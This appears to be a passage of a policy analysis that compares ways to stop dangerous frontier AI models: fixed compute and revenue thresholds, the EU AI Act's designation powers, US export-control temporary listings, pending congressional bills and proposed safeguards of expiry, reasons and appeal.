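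No one has reported that the White House changed or suppressed a test result. Supporters of the arrangement told the Associated Press that closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. The center was already exposed to politics, because its parent department is run by Lutnick, a political appointee who signed the letter against Anthropic. The most serious loss so far may be the published reports, because other researchers could use them to check whether the center judged different companies' models by the same standard.

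### Companies lobby over fixed criteria too

Companies can still influence regulation that uses a published threshold by lobbying over the number before it becomes law, and New York's RAISE Act shows that they can gain from this. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. Technology companies and their trade groups opposed it, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. A political group funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also tried to defeat the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress.

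In the final version, lawmakers replaced the spending test with California's cutoff of $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties. They also cut the maximum fine for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The new cutoff helps a startup that has raised billions of dollars but sells little. The original bill would have imposed the full duties on such a company once it had spent enough on training, but it now has lighter duties until its revenue reaches the cutoff.

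The law still imposes duties on the largest developers, so it does not serve only the industry's interests. Matching California's rules also saves everyone some trouble, and Hochul may have found that argument persuasive on its merits. Outsiders can see what changed but not what the companies' representatives told her, so even a fixed rule is made partly in private.

Anthropic's campaign for a lower federal threshold raises the opposite suspicion, that a company wants regulation to burden its rivals. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. Stigler's theory partly supports that kind of worry, because a rich company can afford paperwork that would strain a small one. But Anthropic expects its proposal to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

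Capability thresholds give developers another way to influence review, since companies help write the tests. OpenAI defined its own "Critical" level for hacking ability. Anthropic is drafting its scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the executive order told agencies to develop the voluntary framework with developers. Officials need the companies' expertise, and a test written without it might be useless. But a company that helps write a test could favor a measure on which its own models look safe, and a startup that wasn't involved would have to accept the result.

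### Which influence is easier to see and correct?

Influence over a published rule is easier to see. Anyone can compare New York's two bills and work out who gained from the amendments. About a year passed after Trump announced the Nvidia deal before the public learned how the company had bargained over its 25 percent, and it learned this only because House committees questioned Huang for 11 hours and released the transcripts. Researchers could study the tariff requests because the government published the decisions. They could not do the same for is-informed letters. Even if they had every letter, a few decisions about a few AI developers would be too small a sample to reveal a bias of 4 points.

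The comparison is less one-sided when it comes to correcting mistakes. The government can withdraw an unfair letter in a day, while a weak threshold may stay in force for years and leave the public unprotected against every developer below it. But the officials who can withdraw the letter are usually the ones who sent it, and a court will rarely make them. A company that is the only one to receive a letter must also contest it alone, while its competitors may be taking its customers. A bad threshold affects many companies, along with the groups that wanted a stronger law, so more people have a reason to get it changed.

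Fixed criteria therefore protect better than discretion against favoritism toward particular companies, and somewhat better against capture by the industry as a whole. Most of that protection comes from publishing the criteria, so a secret criterion like the NSA's classified threshold protects much less.

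## Can discretion be bounded by rules?

Rules can bound discretion at least partly. A law can set a published criterion for ordinary cases and give officials a limited power to act on dangerous models that the criterion misses. The European Union has such a law, although the European Commission does not appear to have used the power. US export law has a temporary classification that turns an official's judgment into a published rule. Several bills in Congress would let the government stop a dangerous model. But an order can hurt a company within days, so a limit on officials' discretion has to work about as fast.

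To compare the designs, suppose an American company trains a closed model called Heron with 8 × 10^24 operations. That is 20 percent below the European compute threshold of 10^25 and 92 percent below the American threshold of 10^26. Because the company trains efficiently, Heron is still about as capable as the leading models, and it can break into a well-defended network without human help.

### Europe's power to designate a model

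Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to meet this test if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 52 gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses that threshold or the company learns that it will. The company can argue in its notification that the model is an exception, but it has to substantiate the argument, and the model remains classified as a systemic risk if the Commission isn't persuaded.

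For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to start the process. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists, who must describe the facts and give their reasons. The Commission then considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Some concern how the developer built the model, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Others concern the model's test results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and how many people and businesses use it.

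The European threshold therefore determines who has to make the case. The company does if its model is above the threshold, and the Commission does if the model is below it. The Commission could probably show that Heron belongs with the most advanced models. A model that was excellent at hacking but mediocre at everything else would be harder to designate.

Heron could stay on the market after designation, but the company would have to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. To have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, the Commission would have to make a request under Article 93. A company that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, except in an emergency.

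A company can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and with detailed new reasons. By then, it would probably have a newer model. The company can also sue in the EU's General Court.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold. One candidate was DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. The company's technical report gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which works out to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. The designation power took effect in August 2025, but the Act gives providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission had little reason to hurry.

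The Commission's power over models below Europe's threshold is hard to judge because the Commission has never used it. The threshold is low, so it may already catch most of the models that worry the Commission, or officials may not have looked closely enough at the models below it.

The Commission can request the technical documentation that the developer of a closed general-purpose model must keep, and its 2025 guidelines treat about 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Heron is well above that. But a document about its training might not reveal that it can break into networks, so someone would still have to test it.

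### Export law's temporary classification

BIS can control an item first and write the permanent rule later. In 2012 it created the 0Y521 series, a temporary place on the Commerce Control List for items that no existing entry describes. The "Y" is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so software goes under 0D521 and technology under 0E521.

Commerce can list an item only if the Defense and State Departments agree that the item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies the control. Exporters then need a license for every destination except Canada. A listing can take effect on the day BIS publishes it, but lasts only a year. BIS can renew it twice, for a year each time, if the United States has proposed the control to the relevant international group. Only the Under Secretary who runs BIS can extend it further. If BIS neither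 renews the listing nor writes a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

On January 6, 2020, BIS used the series for software that analyzes satellite images. An analyst could use such software to train a neural network to pick out trucks or houses, for example. The entry covered only software with all four of these features:

- It let the user mark examples of an object through a graphical interface.
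- It evened out differences in scale, color and rotation among the examples.
- It trained the network on them.
- It used the network to find the object in new images.

The rule took effect immediately, and BIS then accepted public comments for two months. It renewed the listing in January 2021 and January 2022. The second renewal ran until January 6, 2023, and no further renewal or permanent entry appears to have followed. If none did, the software went back to EAR99.

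The time limit worked, since the control apparently ended without a lawsuit or a trade deal. The classification was less successful at leading to a lasting rule. After three years BIS seems to have had no permanent control to replace it, and a developer could have avoided the temporary one by leaving out a single feature, such as the graphical interface.

### Could BIS list an AI model?

Mayer Brown suggested in June 2026 that BIS could use 0Y521 for AI models. Once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, they could publish an entry so that every developer would know where the government's concern begins.

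This would correct several faults of the June letter. Commerce would have needed the agreement of Defense and State, and would have had to describe the danger in technical terms that a developer could check before a launch. The entry would also have applied to Anthropic's competitors.

Writing that description would be difficult. An entry based on computation would miss Heron unless BIS set the threshold very low. An entry based on hacking ability would need a test, and the government keeps its own test secret. BIS could describe the ability in general terms, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, but borderline cases would then be as unclear as they are under the August framework.

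A listing would also not settle the main legal doubt, which is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A listing could cover sending Heron's weights abroad, but if remote use isn't an export, foreigners could still use Heron on an American server. Americans could use it in any case, because export law does not control a sale from one American to another.

Renewal might also be awkward. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the international group that handles most dual-use software, has 42 member countries, including Russia, and decides by consensus. Russia could not end the temporary control by objecting, because the United States would only have to submit a proposal to renew the listing. But Russia could block the permanent multilateral control that the classification is supposed to lead to.

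### Bills that would let officials stop a model

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and Trahan released a revised version in November. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

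Such a developer would have to hire an independent verification organization that holds a government license. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the developer and the Commerce Department on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have a reason to report a client's problems, because it would lose its license if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate protection. It would keep the license if it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

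These duties would not apply to Heron because it is below the threshold. They probably would not apply even if its developer had another model above 10^26, since they concern frontier models and Heron would not count as one.

The official in charge could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. The bill also directs the official to choose a level that covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking more efficient algorithms into account. These provisions conflict because more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication, longer than the time between some major model releases.

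According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revision adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI systems that improve themselves and makes the bill a federal minimum. The July version would have overridden state safeguards. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized that provision in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, and objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations.

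Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It also relies on independent verifiers.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three bills. It would give officials the best chance of finding out about Heron, provided the bill's definition of a frontier model covered Heron.

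Under the SAFE AI Act, the Secretary's emergency powers to halt models would take effect almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Models can improve much faster than that. Eight weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which beat a hacking test that GPT-5.6 failed. So for more than a year, the Secretary might be able to halt models before the evaluators and standards meant to guide those decisions are in place.

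A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals only with emergencies. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence.

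Senators have been negotiating their own bill. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that their draft would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A month later, the negotiators still appeared far from a deal, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

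The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will still need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

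California may act sooner. In November, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed letting the state order an emergency shutdown if a catastrophe were imminent. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations, starting in January.

### Amodei's pause and waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for the government to have the power to block AI models, both before and after the June letter. On June 10, two days before the letter arrived, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his view that a frontier model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model did not meet high safety standards. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that he wanted the government to be able to act when third-party assessments showed unacceptable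 risks.

"Unacceptable risk" is also the test for an is-informed letter. Under Amodei's proposal, though, officials would need an outside assessment to support their judgment. Anthropic also warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power" in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would hold back its newest model for six weeks, or longer if its safeguards were not ready by January. He said the government could slow AI development in general by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or by stopping them from training and releasing new models until they had developed matching safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei prefers the second approach because it rewards companies for building safer models. Amodei suggested a law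 that would let CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing center, decide when a pause was warranted.

Anthropic will also experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train future models. Lawmakers could make a similar wait compulsory. A fixed waiting period is predictable, and it would give testers time to examine a model like Heron before its developer relied on it internally. However, once the two weeks ended, the developer could go ahead whatever the testers had found, unless someone had the power to stop the developer.

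Amodei has a commercial reason to want a law, since a competitor could gain customers while Anthropic waits. That doesn't make the idea wrong, but it is a reason to check who the law would cover. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that it cover companies with models above 10^25 operations that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Heron is too small to meet that test. Anthropic said that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

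The proposals would treat Heron differently:

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Standard | Would it reach Heron? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk (July text) | No, under the July text |
| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator | The developer needs approval before release | Only if licensing covered efficient models of its size |
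| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary | Failure to meet government standards, or unacceptable danger | Only if it counted as a frontier model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials | The system could cause catastrophic harm | Only if it counted among the most advanced systems and officials knew about it |
| Amodei's November proposal | CAISSI | Safeguards must match the model's abilities | Depends on whom a law covered |

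### Disagreement over the power to block

Some people oppose any power to block a release. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. A blueprint that a frontier developer, apparently OpenAI, published in June would require testing but would not let officials block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that a model's developer could release it once a deadline had passed.

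A deadline like that would protect companies from open-ended reviews like OpenAI's in June. But if testers found that Heron could break into hospitals, its developer could still release it on schedule. Officials would then have to rely on persuasion, or on an is-informed letter with its legal problems.

Others object mainly to powers without published standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that in June the administration created a licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Daniel King, a research fellow at the same think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act because its verifiers could adapt their methods as models changed, without Congress writing detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is useful only for judging models above the Act's threshold, because the Act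 does not cover those below it.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told Axios that a government approval tied to each release would be under time pressure and might be rushed. She would prefer regular assessments, perhaps quarterly, of the most capable models inside each company. This design suits Heron well because testers would choose models by capability and could find one that the company had no plans to sell. The assessments alone would not give anyone the power to stop what testers found, so they would work best with one of the blocking powers.

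### Expiry, reasons and appeal

The powers that already exist give companies different protections:

| Power | Who decides | Standard | Time limit | How a company can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | Usually a Deputy Assistant Secretary of Commerce; the Secretary in June 2026 | "Unacceptable risk" of certain uses or users | None | Apply for a license, or sue on narrow grounds |
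| 0Y521 listing | Commerce, with Defense and State | Significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons | One year, with renewals | Apply for a license, comment on the rule, or sue on the same narrow grounds |
| EU designation | European Commission | Capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models | None | Ask for reassessment after six months, or sue |
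| EU request to restrict or withdraw a model | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | None | Respond within at least ten working days, except in an emergency, or sue |

A time limit has to be short to be useful. The June letter lasted 18 days and the 2025 letters lasted up to 40, so the one-year limit on a 0Y521 listing would not have shortened any of them. American courts face a similar problem with temporary restraining orders, which a federal judge can issue without hearing the other side. An order issued this way expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to an extension.

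If the June letter had been subject to a 14-day limit, it would have expired on June 26, the day Lutnick let approved institutions use Mythos 5 again. He would have had to justify keeping Fable 5 offline for the last four days. That is a modest gain, but the limit might have mattered more at the beginning, because officials would have known on June 12 that they had two weeks to gather evidence and explain what Anthropic had to fix.

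One objection to a deadline is that a dangerous model could come back online because officials missed it. Congress could allow renewals but require someone else to approve them. For example, Commerce could act alone for two weeks and then need the agreement of Defense and State, which it already needs for a 0Y521 listing. In a real emergency, officials could probably get that agreement, since they would have had two weeks to show the other departments the evidence.

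If officials gave written reasons, the company would also know what to fix. EU law requires the Commission to state the exact grounds when it restricts a model. American officials could give the details to the company in confidence and publish a summary once the flaw was fixed, so that attackers would learn little from it. Other developers could learn from these summaries which abilities and safeguards had mattered, and lawmakers could use them to write a published criterion.

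An appeal is the hardest safeguard to make fast. A full case in the EU's General Court often takes more than a year, and American lawsuits over AI and export controls have taken months or years. A judge also needs help to decide whether a jailbreak is serious. The FRONTIER Act would set up expert panels on particular catastrophic risks to advise on licensing verifiers. Congress could have a similar panel, whose members hold security clearances, review a stop order within a week. The panel's decision could then be appealed to a court. The order could stay in force during that week, so an appeal would not put a dangerous model back online.

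Officials could easily avoid all these safeguards if they applied only to a new power. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing under its own review process, but it leaves export-control powers untouched. If Congress created a power to block releases, with deadlines, reasons and appeals, but left is-informed letters as they are, officials could still send a letter instead. To prevent that, the law would have to make the new procedure the only way to stop a model's release, or apply the same protections to letters about AI models.

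Officials can also make demands without issuing an order. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force it set up in October, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A developer can't appeal an informal request and might comply because it fears a letter. Limits on letters would weaken that threat but leave the government other ways to reward or punish a company, such as through federal contracts.
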